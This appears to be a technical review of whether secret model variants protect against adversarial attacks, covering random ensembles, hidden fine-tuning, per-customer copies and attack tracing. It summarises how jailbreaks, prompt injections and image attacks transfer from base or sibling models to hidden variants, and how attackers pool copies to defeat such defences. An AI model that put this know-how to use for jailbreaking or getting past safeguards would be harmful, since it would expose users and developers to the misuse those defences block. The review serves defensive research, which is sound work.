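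and the best choice is then 50:50, which gives an error rate of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). With error rates of 50% and 54% and P at 10%, the random choice has an error rate of 47%, three points better than the better model. If P were 3%, the developer should use the better model every time. This also explains why the earlier mixture failed. Its second classifier had no resistance to a direct attack, so its error rate was far higher than the first's and no realistic P could make up the difference. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that P is hard to make large in practice, because attacks carry over from one model to another.

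Guided by that result, they trained a better set of models. Five small networks, one chosen at random for each image, had 47.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.0% for a single network, and accuracy on normal images rose from 73.2% to 76.3%. Two larger designs gained between three and four points under attack. These gains are real and require no more computing per image than a single network, but they are small. In the best case, the error rate under attack fell from 58.0% to 52.7%, an improvement of about 0.14 bits. With five equally good models whose weaknesses never overlapped, it could in theory have fallen to 11.6%.

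In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to random weight noise, which they treat as a random choice among infinitely many models. They proved that the error rate of any random classifier under attack equals the average error rate of its members when each is attacked separately, minus the "matching penny gap". Suppose an attacker altering one image could fool 80 of 100 noisy copies of a model by attacking each copy separately, but no single altered version fools more than 60. The gap for that image is 20 percentage points. If one version fools all 80, the gap is zero and the random choice adds no protection. Small noise leaves the copies nearly identical, so one input will usually fool all the copies that can be fooled. To create a gap, the noise has to be large enough to overcome the margin by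 which the attack succeeds, and that much noise is also likely to damage the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

They also proved that, for problems with two classes, every random classifier has a fixed counterpart that does better against the best attack. For a random choice among several models, that counterpart is a weighted vote of the same models. This result appears to conflict with that of Pinot and colleagues because they penalise the attacker for altering inputs, and this proof does not. If a public vote can do as well as a secret choice, the benefit comes from combining different models, not from hiding which one will answer. A random choice still takes less computation, because the vote has to run every model. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) caution in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that two-class results give only limited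 insight into problems with more classes, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to turn a random classifier into a fixed one, for critical decisions where the same input should always get the same answer. The developer draws several sets of random numbers in advance, runs the classifier with each and takes a majority vote. With enough draws, the fixed classifier is very likely to be about as robust as the random one. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can choose from.

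### Noise in a language model's input

Researchers have also tried randomly changing a language model's prompt or its internal representation of the prompt. These experiments don't change the weights, so they give little direct evidence about noisy weights, but they show when randomness can separate attacks from ordinary requests.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examines jailbreaks that add a computed string of characters, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. Inserting random characters amounting to 10% of the suffix, or changing a continuous stretch of that length, cut the attacks' success rate to below 1%. The SmoothLLM defence builds on this finding. In terms of the margin formula, the attack is far more sensitive to the noise than an ordinary request is, because a model, like a person, can usually understand a sentence with a few typing errors.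 Noise in the weights lacks this advantage because the attack and the ordinary request both pass through the same altered model. The suffixes were prepared without random changes in mind, so this result doesn't show how an adaptive attacker would do.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) proposes a defence called RESTA. It adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model, and combines the results from the noisy versions as the model writes its answer. In the paper's experiments, RESTA made jailbreaks succeed less often while the model stayed useful. The paper presents these results as an initial proof of concept and leaves comparisons with other defences for later work.

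Many jailbreaks don't depend on fragile strings or on access to the weights. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks and defences, lists 34 attack methods, only six of which require white-box access. Most of the others rewrite the request in ordinary language, for example as a role-play or a series of innocent-looking questions, and refine it using the model's replies. A prompt that works through its meaning probably succeeds by a larger margin than a computed string, so small random changes to the weights should affect it less.

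Xu and colleagues also note that a single success rate can hide how much an attack's results vary from run to run. This matters especially for a defence based on redrawn noise, because the same input can succeed on one request and fail on the next. They add that defences which need several passes through the model can multiply the cost of serving it. A developer who combines ten noisy passes has to run them for every user request, whereas an attacker who averages over ten draws runs them only while preparing an input.

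## Undisclosed fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in whatever direction improves its answers to a chosen set of examples, whereas random noise moves them in no particular direction, which limits how much it can disturb an attack. Companies that build on a published model usually fine-tune it anyway, to make it better at coding or customer service, so they get a secret variant if they keep the data and the procedure to themselves. A developer whose weights have been stolen could also fine-tune its model in secret. The strength of this defence depends on how many of the attacks prepared on the base model still work after fine-tuning.

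### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it usually changes them only a little. Tan and colleagues, whose experiments provide most of the evidence on this question, trained models on 8,000 to 80,000 examples, showing each example once. With 20,000 examples in batches of 16, training makes 1,250 small adjustments to the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a run took about 45 minutes on eight high-end processors.

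Low-rank fine-tuning, known as LoRA, allows even less change. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to some of the tables (matrices) that hold them. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so the developer trains only 65,536 numbers. Tan and colleagues corrected two matrices in each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and the corrections had about 0.06% as many parameters as the model.

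Fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's internal machinery in place. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Llama 3.1, a published model from Meta, with Foundation-Sec, a security model fine-tuned from it, at classifying PowerShell commands (instructions to a Windows computer). Both models work in broadly the same way, with an early component detecting the relevant features and late ones combining them. Fine-tuning made the decision depend on fewer of the late components and on particular PowerShell terms. The paper argues that this kind of training also creates new weaknesses, which standard tests miss.

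An attack that depends on mechanisms inherited from the base model should therefore survive fine-tuning more often than one that depends on details the training changes. Tan and colleagues found signs of this difference in the base model. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the base model's internal state as it processed a jailbreak, whether the same jailbreak would work on fine-tuned versions. The classifier also worked on fine-tuned versions it had not been trained on, and its predictions were more accurate when it used the model's later layers. At the last layer of one Llama 2 model, it was right 77% of the time. An attacker can therefore get a fair idea of which inputs will survive a hidden change before sending any of them.

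### Attacking a fine-tuned model through its base

Tan and colleagues took eight published chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families. They fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics problems. The attacker had the base weights but couldn't query the fine-tuned target. The test used 100 harmful requests from a standard list, and another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. Without an attack, the fine-tuned models refused almost every request, just as their base models did.

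The standard attack was GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request. When Tan and colleagues computed the string on the base model, the attack succeeded on an average of 22% of requests across the eight fine-tuned models, ranging from 9.4% to 39.6% depending on the base. When they computed it directly on the fine-tuned models, the average was 50%, ranging from 29.6% to 70.2%.

GCG's average success rate was 48% on the base models, almost the same as when it was computed directly on the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning had therefore not made the models harder to attack. The attacks failed more often only because the attacker had the wrong weights, which is the effect a secret variant is supposed to have.

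Tan and colleagues then built an attack for this setting. It succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of requests to the fine-tuned models, with an average of 76%. It did better on all eight models than GCG did with full access to the fine-tuned weights.

These percentages include inputs that failed on the base model, so the table also gives the transfer rate and the value of the secret in bits, both calculated from averages over the eight models. AutoDAN searches for readable prompts instead of adding a computed string, and SCAV is an earlier attack that uses the model's internal states.

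| Attack prepared on the base model | Success on the base model | Success on the fine-tuned models | Transfer rate | Value of the secret in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 48% | 22% | 46% | 1.1 |
| AutoDAN | 60% | 37% | 63% | 0.7 |
| SCAV | 74% | 50% | 68% | 0.6 |
| Tan and colleagues' attack | 95% | 76% | 80% | 0.3 |

The GCG results are somewhat encouraging for defenders. On five of the eight base models, fewer than half of the GCG inputs that worked on the base model also worked after fine-tuning, a lower rate than random noise could produce under the margin argument. On those models, hidden fine-tuning would block more than half of the attacks from someone who uses a well-known tool without adapting it.

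Against an attacker who expects the change, the secret adds about a third of a bit of security. Measuring the defence by GCG alone would be a mistake, since AutoDAN and SCAV already existed and the change weakened both much less. AutoDAN's result also fits the idea that prompts that work through their meaning have a larger margin than computed strings, and so survive larger changes to the model.

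### Why the attacker doesn't need to know the training data

Nobody can count the datasets and settings that a developer might have chosen for hidden fine-tuning, which made it seem hard to assess as a key, but the experiments suggest that the number hardly matters. The new attack uses the base weights and other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which an attacker can make or download. The main experiments used four of these versions, none trained on the target's task. On one Llama 2 target, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with one such version, 65% with two and 67% with three.

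These other versions didn't have to resemble the target. Against a model fine-tuned on programming tasks, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when none of the attacker's versions had seen such tasks, and 72% when one of them had. The developer's settings didn't make much difference either. Success barely changed when Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and it was 73% instead of 69% when they changed the format of the training examples.

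Even GCG improves when the attacker adds a second relative of the target. Attacks computed on a Llama 2 chat model alone succeeded on 24% of requests to that model's fine-tuned versions. Adding Vicuna, another fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2, raised the success rate to 40%, not far below the 47% GCG reached with direct access.

Tan and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that added random noise to the last layer of the base model at every step, so that the input would have to withstand changed weights. It averaged 25% on the fine-tuned models, compared with 22% for ordinary GCG. An attacker who faces fine-tuning does better with fine-tuned copies than with noisy ones, presumably because fine-tuning doesn't change the weights at random.

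When the attacker could also query the target, the new attack's success rate on the five Llama 2 versions rose from 66–78% to 75–85%. Two attacks that used only queries, without the base weights, succeeded on at most 5% of requests to those models. For this family, the stolen weights helped the attacker far more than access to the service did.

### Other changes to the model

A developer might combine fine-tuning with other changes, or use a gentler form of it. Tan and colleagues repeated their attack on models fine-tuned on one set of general instructions, with these results across the eight base models:

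| Change to the model | Lowest success | Highest success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62% | 83% | 75% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 66% | 85% | 77% |
| Full fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback | 54% | 76% | 67% |
| Full fine-tuning, weights rounded to 8 bits | 62% | 86% | 76% |
| Full fine-tuning, weights rounded to 4 bits | 57% | 82% | 74% |
| Full fine-tuning, watermarked output | 64% | 85% | 76% |

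Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people, or a second model trained on their ratings, rate highly. It was the only change that clearly reduced the attack's success, by about eight points. It is also the only change in the table that adds further training aimed at the model's behaviour.

Developers round a model's weights, which is called quantisation, so that it takes fewer resources to run. Quantisation shifts every weight slightly, as a small amount of noise would, and had about as little effect on the attack. Watermarking biases the model's choice of words, without changing the weights, so that a detector can later recognise the text. Neither change is useful as a secret defence against this attack.

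### Limits of the evidence

The fine-tuning in these experiments was ordinary task training, not designed to stop attacks from carrying over. The figures therefore show how much protection a developer gets as a side effect, and training designed for that purpose might give more.

The models were also small, though Tan and colleagues did test two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Their attack succeeded on 52% to 64% of requests to these models, compared with 66% to 81% on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models of the same generations. They fine-tuned the larger models only by the low-rank method, which leaves the base weights frozen and might help the attacker. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the attack would work as well after full fine-tuning at that size. Frontier commercial models may also receive far more additional training than one pass through a few thousand examples.

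Some of the successful answers were of little use to an attacker. Two people read 50 answers from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions, all of which the automatic judge had counted as harmful. They found specific, usable content in 37, while the other 13 engaged with the request but were vague or incomplete. If that proportion holds for all the answers from this model that the judge counted as harmful, the attack's success rate falls from 69% to about 51% when only usable answers are counted.

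A commercial service normally has separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. The experiments included only a simple filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It stopped none of the new attack's prompts, because they read as natural language. A classifier that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful would be a more serious obstacle. Other defences changed the model itself. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data reduced the attack's average success from 76% to 65%, and circuit breakers, which train the model to disrupt its own internal states when it starts to produce harmful text, reduced it to 59%.

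No independent group seems to have repeated the study yet.

### How closely related the models have to be

Attacks transfer better between some related models than others. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared models from three families by how similarly they represent the same harmful prompts internally. Within a family, more similar models shared more GCG attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be an exact match between the rankings). Between families, the correlation was weaker and negative (−0.34). Similarity is therefore a useful guide to how well attacks transfer only among related models, such as a secret variant and its base.

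Attacks that hijack an AI agent follow the same pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports on injected instructions computed on Qwen3-4B, a small published model, and sent unchanged to other models. The test included only tasks on which the attack had worked at least some of the time on the small model. Instructions computed for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on the small model and 24.7% of the time on Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family. Instructions computed to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on the small model and 36.0% on the larger one. Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from other developers. The Qwen3 models differ in size, so none is a fine-tuned copy of another. A fine-tuned copy of the small model would presumably be more vulnerable than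 the larger model was.

The new jailbreak attack depended less on the model used to prepare it. When Tan and colleagues prepared it on a different base model from the target's, it still often succeeded more than 60% of the time. In one case, prompts prepared on Qwen-7B worked more often on fine-tuned DeepSeek models than on fine-tuned Qwen models. Part of what the attack exploits must therefore be common to many chat models rather than inherited from one base. Secret fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a weakness that unrelated models share.

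### Models that take images

The strongest evidence for the defender comes from models that accept images as well as text. An attacker can alter an image so that the model complies with harmful requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried on a large scale to make such images transfer from one model to another and mostly failed. Some transfer occurred between models that had started from identical weights, when one of them had received more training or additional data. None occurred between models trained in one stage and models trained in two, even when they had started from the same weights.

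Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that whether an attack transfers to another model depends heavily on how the visual part of the model passes its output to the language part. They also suspect that an image gives the attacker so much freedom that the resulting picture is fitted to one set of weights. Their findings imply that a modest change in training could protect a secret variant from altered images.

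Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL, a published model that reads images, on 3,927 examples meant to improve its safety. Images that the attacker could alter without limit succeeded on 98.8% of harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter base model. They succeeded on 43.1% when only the language part was fine-tuned, and on none when the visual part was fine-tuned too.

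Wang and colleagues then designed images to keep working when the weights of the model's visual part changed, and added a sentence telling the model how to begin its answer. This attack succeeded on 86.5% of requests to the fully retrained model. The success rate fell to 1.9% when the images were not prepared for changed weights, so the zero in the earlier test had depended on the attacker not allowing for a change. The preparation used random noise, which helped little in Tan and colleagues' version of the method for language models.

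The 86.5% is a generous measure of harm, since it counts any answer that begins with a set phrase and contains no words of refusal. A separate test used the images without the added sentence and had the retrained model continue passages of text. The share of continuations that an automatic scorer rated as toxic in some way rose from 15% to 58%, so the images had an effect on their own. The images didn't transfer well to GPT-4o or even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next version in the same family. Training a new generation of a model seems to stop attacks that fine-tuning doesn't, but it costs far more.

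Wang and colleagues also found a danger in fine-tuning that is unrelated to transfer. They trained the language part of the 7-billion-parameter model on 205,000 ordinary examples, with no special attention to safety. Without any attack, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0.4% to 45.4%. Altered images made using the base model rarely produced the attacker's exact target answer, but the fine-tuned model failed to refuse 76% to 91% of the time when given them. A developer who checked only for the target answer would think the hidden change had worked, although the model had become much less safe.

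A later paper, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), suggests that image attacks fail to transfer partly because attackers optimise the images in a way that fits them too closely to the model used to make them. It reports that images made with a smoother method transfer much better between models.

Attacks computed on a model's ancestor can still work after the model has learned a very different job. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tests this on OpenVLA, a robot-control model descended from the image-reading model Prismatic-7B. The attacker computes a printed-style patch on another model and places it in the robot's view. With patches computed on Prismatic, the robot completed between 33% and 41% of its tasks, depending on the version of the attack. With patches from LLaVA-1.5, which shares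 OpenVLA's language component but not its visual one, it completed about 44% to 45%. Patches from a model that shares neither component did little more than a random patch. A developer who wants to stop visual attacks from transferring should therefore change the visual component, as Wang and colleagues' results also indicate.

### Fine-tuning chosen to break transfer

Tan and colleagues propose a defence that uses an explicit secret key. Before fine-tuning, the developer reorders the units inside the base model and rescales parts of its attention mechanism, which determines how the model relates one word to another. The key specifies the order and the scales. These changes cancel out, so the model's answers stay exactly the same, and the developer then fine-tunes it as usual. The developer can publish the method and keep only the key secret.

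The defence reduced the attack's average success rate from 76% to 26%, ranging from 16% to 34% across the eight base models. It had little effect on quality. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 28.3% to 29.3%, while the share of valid programs fell by three to four percentage points on two programming tests.

The protection must come from the fine-tuning that follows, because until then every input that works on the base model also works on the transformed one. Reordering alone shouldn't help, since training treats all units alike and would produce the same model in a different order. Rescaling can make a difference, because a training step of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one, so the model trains differently. This is an inference, since the published figures cover the transformation and the fine-tuning together.

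The number of possible keys is enormous, but the attack transfers about 28% of the time, so the secret provides only 1.9 bits of protection. Tan and colleagues also tested an attacker who picks a key at random, transforms and fine-tunes a copy of the model, and prepares inputs on that copy. Across three base models, the best of ten guesses averaged 30% success, compared with 25% for the ordinary attack. Each guess took about 12 hours of processor time. They tried the keys one at a time, and an adaptive attacker who looked for inputs that work under many keys at once would be a harder test. They concede that someone who obtained the protected weights could approximate the key.

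Wertheizer and colleagues instead used low-rank fine-tuning to push a model's internal representation of harmful requests away from that of a second model. Other parts of the training objective encourage refusals and keep harmless answers stable. The training needs only 30 harmful prompts, no examples of attacks, and 15 to 30 minutes on one processor. They tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters against GCG attacks prepared on other models. At most 1.1% of the attacks succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 36% before it on Mistral, the most vulnerable model.

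Earlier defences sometimes achieved similar protection by ruining the model. Circuit breakers turned 77% of harmless answers from a Llama 3 model into gibberish, whereas the new method produced none. Its side effects were smaller: scores on a broad knowledge test fell by up to 1.5 points, and one of the five models' refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 12.8 points on one test. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed the part of the training that separates the two models, transferred attacks on Mistral still failed, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 32 points instead of 4. For that model, the training towards refusal was enough to stop the attacks, and the separation mainly kept the model usable.

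The attacks in this test came from other models, so the result doesn't directly cover a thief who has the defended model's own base. *Snare* (2026) examines that case and reports almost no transfer of adversarial suffixes between base models and low-rank adapted versions, in either direction, across three model families. By contrast, Tan and colleagues' attack succeeded on 66% to 85% of requests to models with low-rank fine-tuning. The results may differ because the adapted models in *Snare* appear to have received the paper's own defensive training, while Tan and colleagues used ordinary task data and a stronger attack.

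Suffixes computed on *Snare*'s adapted models also failed on those models. Wertheizer and colleagues found that their training reduced the success of most attacks prepared with full access to the defended weights. In both cases, much of the protection comes from the model being harder to attack, and that part would remain if the developer published the training method. Tan and colleagues' models were as easy to attack after ordinary fine-tuning as before, so any protection it gave depended entirely on keeping the new weights from the attacker.

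## A different variant for each customer

If a developer serves the same secret variant to everyone, an input that makes it misbehave for one customer will usually do the same for the others. Customers can find such inputs by experimenting with the service, without stolen weights. To stop one customer's discovery from working on the rest, the developer can give each customer a copy with its own hidden change. Nearly all the research on this idea concerns image classifiers.

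### The buyer and the road sign

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells a classifier to many buyers, one of whom wants to attack another. For example, the attacker might own a self-driving car and alter a road sign until his own car misreads it, then put the sign where the victim's car will pass. Finding an alteration that works could take about 10,000 tries. The attacker can make these on his own car, but he gets only one or a few tries at the victim's.

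The attacker in this study may know how the seller makes the copies. He sees only the label his copy gives each image, not the scores behind it, and he can't read the weights, which stay on the seller's server or inside tamper-resistant hardware. He also lacks the training data and the seed, a random number that determines how his copy differs from the original. Zhang and colleagues treat the seed as a secret key, and the seller can easily draw a new one.

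The simplest way to make distinct copies is to train each one separately with different random settings. This took about 3,800 seconds per copy for Zhang and colleagues' classifier, so copies for a thousand buyers would take about 44 days of processor time. Other researchers had trained several models together so that attacks on one would fail on the rest, but the computation grows with the square of the number of models, and the two studies that Zhang and colleagues cite produced only two and six models.

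They therefore trained one original model and changed it for each buyer without further training, a method they call parameter rewriting. Despite the name, the method mostly leaves the learned weights unchanged and combines the original model's scores with a second set of scores that depends on the seed.

### Drawing the attacker to the wrong place

One kind of rewriter uses attractors. An attacker usually searches for an adversarial example by following the small changes that lower the correct class's score fastest. Attractors add steep artificial slopes to the scores, which lead the search to a weakness that exists only in that copy. Another buyer's copy has its slopes in different places, so it should still label the altered image correctly.

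The simpler version, which this section calls the single-pattern attractor, draws one random pattern for each class from the seed and raises a class's score according to how well the image matches its pattern. The grid attractor uses several patterns per class. It measures the image against each one, and the score depends on how close each result is to a mark on an evenly spaced scale. Because the marks repeat, the score rises and falls many times as the image changes, and it changes steeply near almost every image.

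Zhang and colleagues checked this before running any attacks. For each of 10,000 images, they found the direction of change that two copies were each most sensitive to, and compared the two directions. In separately trained copies, the directions were often similar. With the grid attractor they were almost unrelated, but with the single-pattern version some images still had nearly the same direction in both copies.

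### Tying classes together

The other kind of rewriter ties each class to a randomly chosen partner. If p is the list of scores from the original model, and πₖ is a reordering of that list set by the seed k, then

copy's scores = (p + α πₖ(p)) ÷ ‖p + α πₖ(p)‖₁

Each class keeps its own score and gains α times its partner's, so α sets the strength of the tie. Dividing by ‖…‖₁, the sum of the list, makes the scores add up to one. Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.8 on CIFAR-10. They could make it this large because the original model usually gives one class a far higher score than any other, so the tie rarely changes the label of an ordinary image.

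The table shows an invented example with three classes and treats the scores as probabilities. In customer A's copy, the dog class gains from the cat score, the cat class from the truck score and the truck class from the dog score. In customer B's copy, the dog class gains from the truck score, the cat class from the dog score and the truck class from the cat score.

| Image | Original model (cat / dog / truck) | Customer A's copy | Customer B's copy |
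|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 90% / 8% / 2% | 51% / 44% / 5% | 54% / 5% / 41% |
| The same photograph, altered by A | 80% / 19% / 1% | 45% / 46% / 9% | 53% / 11% / 36% |

A small alteration is enough to make A's copy label the cat a dog, while B's copy and the original model still label it a cat.

The ties stay secret only if the service shows labels without scores. A's copy gives an ordinary photograph of a cat a 44% score for dog, which reveals that the dog class is tied to the cat class. Anyone who could see the scores could find the whole pattern with one photograph per class.

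A classifier with n classes allows n! different patterns, or about 3.6 million for ten classes. The protection is weaker than that, because the tie that A exploited involves only one pair of classes. With ten classes, about one copy in ten will have the same tie by chance.

### How many attacks carried over

Zhang and colleagues tested the rewriters on CIFAR-10 and on a 43-class set of German traffic signs. They used three published attacks, Boundary, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, which need only the model's predicted label. The table gives the transfer rate between two buyers' copies as a percentage.

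| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: Boundary | CIFAR-10: HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10: GeoDA | Signs: Boundary | Signs: HopSkipJump | Signs: GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tied classes | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Single-pattern attractor | 40.1 | 47.7 | 39.1 | 28.4 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| Grid attractor | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
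| Grid attractor and separate training | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The grid attractor did best, letting through 2.5% of HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on traffic signs, compared with 5.8% and 7.0% for separately trained copies. (The paper's abstract gives 6.5% instead of 7.0%.) The single-pattern attractor did worst, letting through up to 47.7%, and Zhang and colleagues don't recommend it.

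Rates of 0.5% and 2.5% correspond to 7.6 and 5.3 bits of protection, far more than ordinary fine-tuning achieved on language models. But an attacker can choose the method, and GeoDA got 9.2% and 8.4% of its images past the grid attractor, which reduces the protection to about 3.5 bits. At the lower rate, about 84 of a thousand cars with different copies would misread a sign made with GeoDA.

The modifications reduced accuracy slightly, from 96.3% to between 94.0% and 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to just over 95% on traffic signs. The grid attractor added 2 kilobytes of storage per copy and 0.4 milliseconds to a 3.5-millisecond classification. Tying classes added almost no overhead.

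Attacks on the attacker's own copy still succeeded about 97% of the time in most tests. Only the Boundary attack on the grid attractor did clearly worse, at 59% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on traffic signs. Giving customers different copies protects them from attacks developed on each other's copies, but it doesn't make any one copy harder to attack. If the method were used for a chatbot, someone who wants harmful material for himself could still jailbreak his own copy. The method would do more against a person who publishes a jailbreak for others to use, or who plants an injected instruction in a web page that many customers' models will read.

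### An attacker who also has the base model

In these tests the attacker had only his own copy. A thief who has stolen the original model, here the base model, is in a stronger position, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this case. The formula for tied classes gives some idea of how well the thief would do.

Suppose the base model gives its top class a probability p. In any copy, that class scores at least p before the scores are scaled to add up to one. A rival class can score at most 1 − p of its own, plus αp if it is tied to the top class. The top class therefore wins in every copy whenever

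p > 1 − p + αp, or p > 1 ÷ (2 − α)

With α = 0.8, the threshold is 83.3%. If the base model's confidence in a label is above that, every customer's copy will give the same label, whatever its seed. This keeps the copies accurate on ordinary images, but it applies equally to altered ones. An attacker with the base weights can keep altering his image until the base model's confidence in a wrong label reaches 90%, and the image will then fool every customer's copy. He may have to change the image more than someone who attacks a single copy, but he doesn't need to know any customer's seed.

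Something similar appears to hold for attractors. A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023), compared two mathematical models of how a rewritten copy behaves. The one that better matched the experiments treats each copy's weaknesses as the base model's weaknesses plus some of its own. An input that exploits one of the base model's weaknesses should then work on every copy. The attractors protect customers by drawing the search away from those shared weaknesses, but someone who searches the base model directly doesn't encounter the attractors.

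### Customers who pool their copies

A customer without the base weights can get part of the same advantage by buying several copies under different names. If he averages the scores of n copies made from the same original, each copy's own component shrinks to 1/n of its size while the shared part stays the same, so the average gets closer to the original model as n grows.

Zhang and colleagues tested a strong version of this in their first paper, assuming that the colluding buyers had reconstructed the weights of all their copies. The buyers attacked the average of these copies and kept only images that also fooled every copy they held. The share of these images that fooled a new victim rose steadily with the number of pooled copies. Copies with grid attractors still resisted the attack better than copies that differed only in training, and the researchers described the loss of protection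 as gradual.

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang and colleagues were less optimistic about the original method. They found that the attack's success rate rose linearly with the number of copies and would reach 100% with enough of them. They also found that an attack nearly always exploited either the attractor or the original model, rather than both equally. The attractor influenced the attack less when the attacker used eight copies instead of one.

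Their remedy is to vary the strength of the attractor from image to image. It is strong where the original model is either nearly undecided between two classes or very sure, and weak in between. With this change, the pooled attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. Accuracy on normal images was 95.1%, slightly better than with the fixed attractor. The success rate of a different pooled attack, tested with up to ten copies, rose much more slowly than before, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would level off.

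The 15% figure is probably too favourable, because it comes from a pooled attack they had devised for the earlier version. The new version also made attacks on a single copy much less successful. HopSkipJump's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.5% to 44.3%. Zhang and colleagues expected this kind of result because the changing attractor can make a search go round in circles. Athalye and colleagues found that most of the defences they broke also misled the attacker's search. The attractor is set just too weak to change the original model's answer where that model is very confident, so every copy would still misclassify an image that the original model confidently misclassifies.

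Pooling matters more when copies are cheap. Forty self-driving cars are expensive, but forty accounts with an online service may cost very little. Attackers can also pool versions over time if a developer keeps releasing replacements. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) studies this case, in which each version faces attacks built on all the earlier ones.

### One key per device

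An earlier system, *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), built a key into the training of each copy. The paper describes a hypothetical company that uses the same classifier in bank-vault security cameras and in cheap home cameras. An attacker can't experiment in the vault, but he can buy the home version and prepare his images on that.

The key is a formula and a threshold, such as 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, where x is a value the network calculates internally as it processes an image. Training penalises values that break this rule, so ordinary images rarely produce them. Adversarial images tend to push internal values to extremes, and a detector raises an alarm if any value breaks the rule. The key also sets random scaling factors inside the network, which lead copies with different keys to learn different weights. The additions increase computation by 0.6% to 7.5%, and the detector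 raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal images.

Shumailov and colleagues report that for the largest network they tested, on CIFAR-10, the detector caught more than 95% of adversarial images. Their detailed results show that rate for one strong attack that alters pictures heavily, but the detector flagged fewer than 1% of images from a standard attack that makes many small steps. Those images cut the accuracy of a copy with a different key from about 94% to 61%. The key helped under a simpler attack with small alterations, where the copy's accuracy was 59%, compared with 50% for two ordinary networks trained from different starting points.

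Keys that look different can still be so similar that an attack on one copy works on another. Attack images made on a copy with the rule 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 worked almost as well on a copy with 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, although the reverse was not true. So the company can't count every possible formula as a usable key, and has to choose keys that are far apart. Stricter rules detect attacks better but make the network harder to train.

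Shumailov and colleagues argue that their system follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because everything except the key can be public. They concede that an attacker who can observe one device's inputs and outputs can still construct images that fool it. They suggest an independent key for each bank's cameras and perhaps several dozen families of key for the mass market, an approach some makers of pay-television cards had also used to limit the spread of attacks. They think a separate key for every device wouldn't be practical when each sells for a few dollars. If a million cameras shared 50 keys equally, an attacker who bought one would have the key of 20,000 of them.

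### Tracing an attack to a customer

Different copies can also help a developer trace the source of an attack. If an adversarial image exploits a weakness that only one customer's copy has, the image is evidence that someone prepared it on that copy. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. The developer could then close the account or replace the copy, and the risk of exposure might deter some attackers.

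Shumailov and colleagues gave four copies of a model different keys, then trained a simple classifier on 5,000 adversarial images to guess which copy each had come from. On 10,000 other images, it was right 72% of the time when a single attack method had produced them all, and 40% of the time when three methods were mixed. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the single-method test, most of its errors came from confusing the two copies with similar keys.

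Later researchers designed the copies for tracing. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, paired each copy with its own small tracer component and identified the likely source of an image from how each candidate's tracer responded to it. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, put a different random mask in each copy as a watermark. Their methods need only one adversarial image, and one of the methods works even if the investigator doesn't have the unaltered original.

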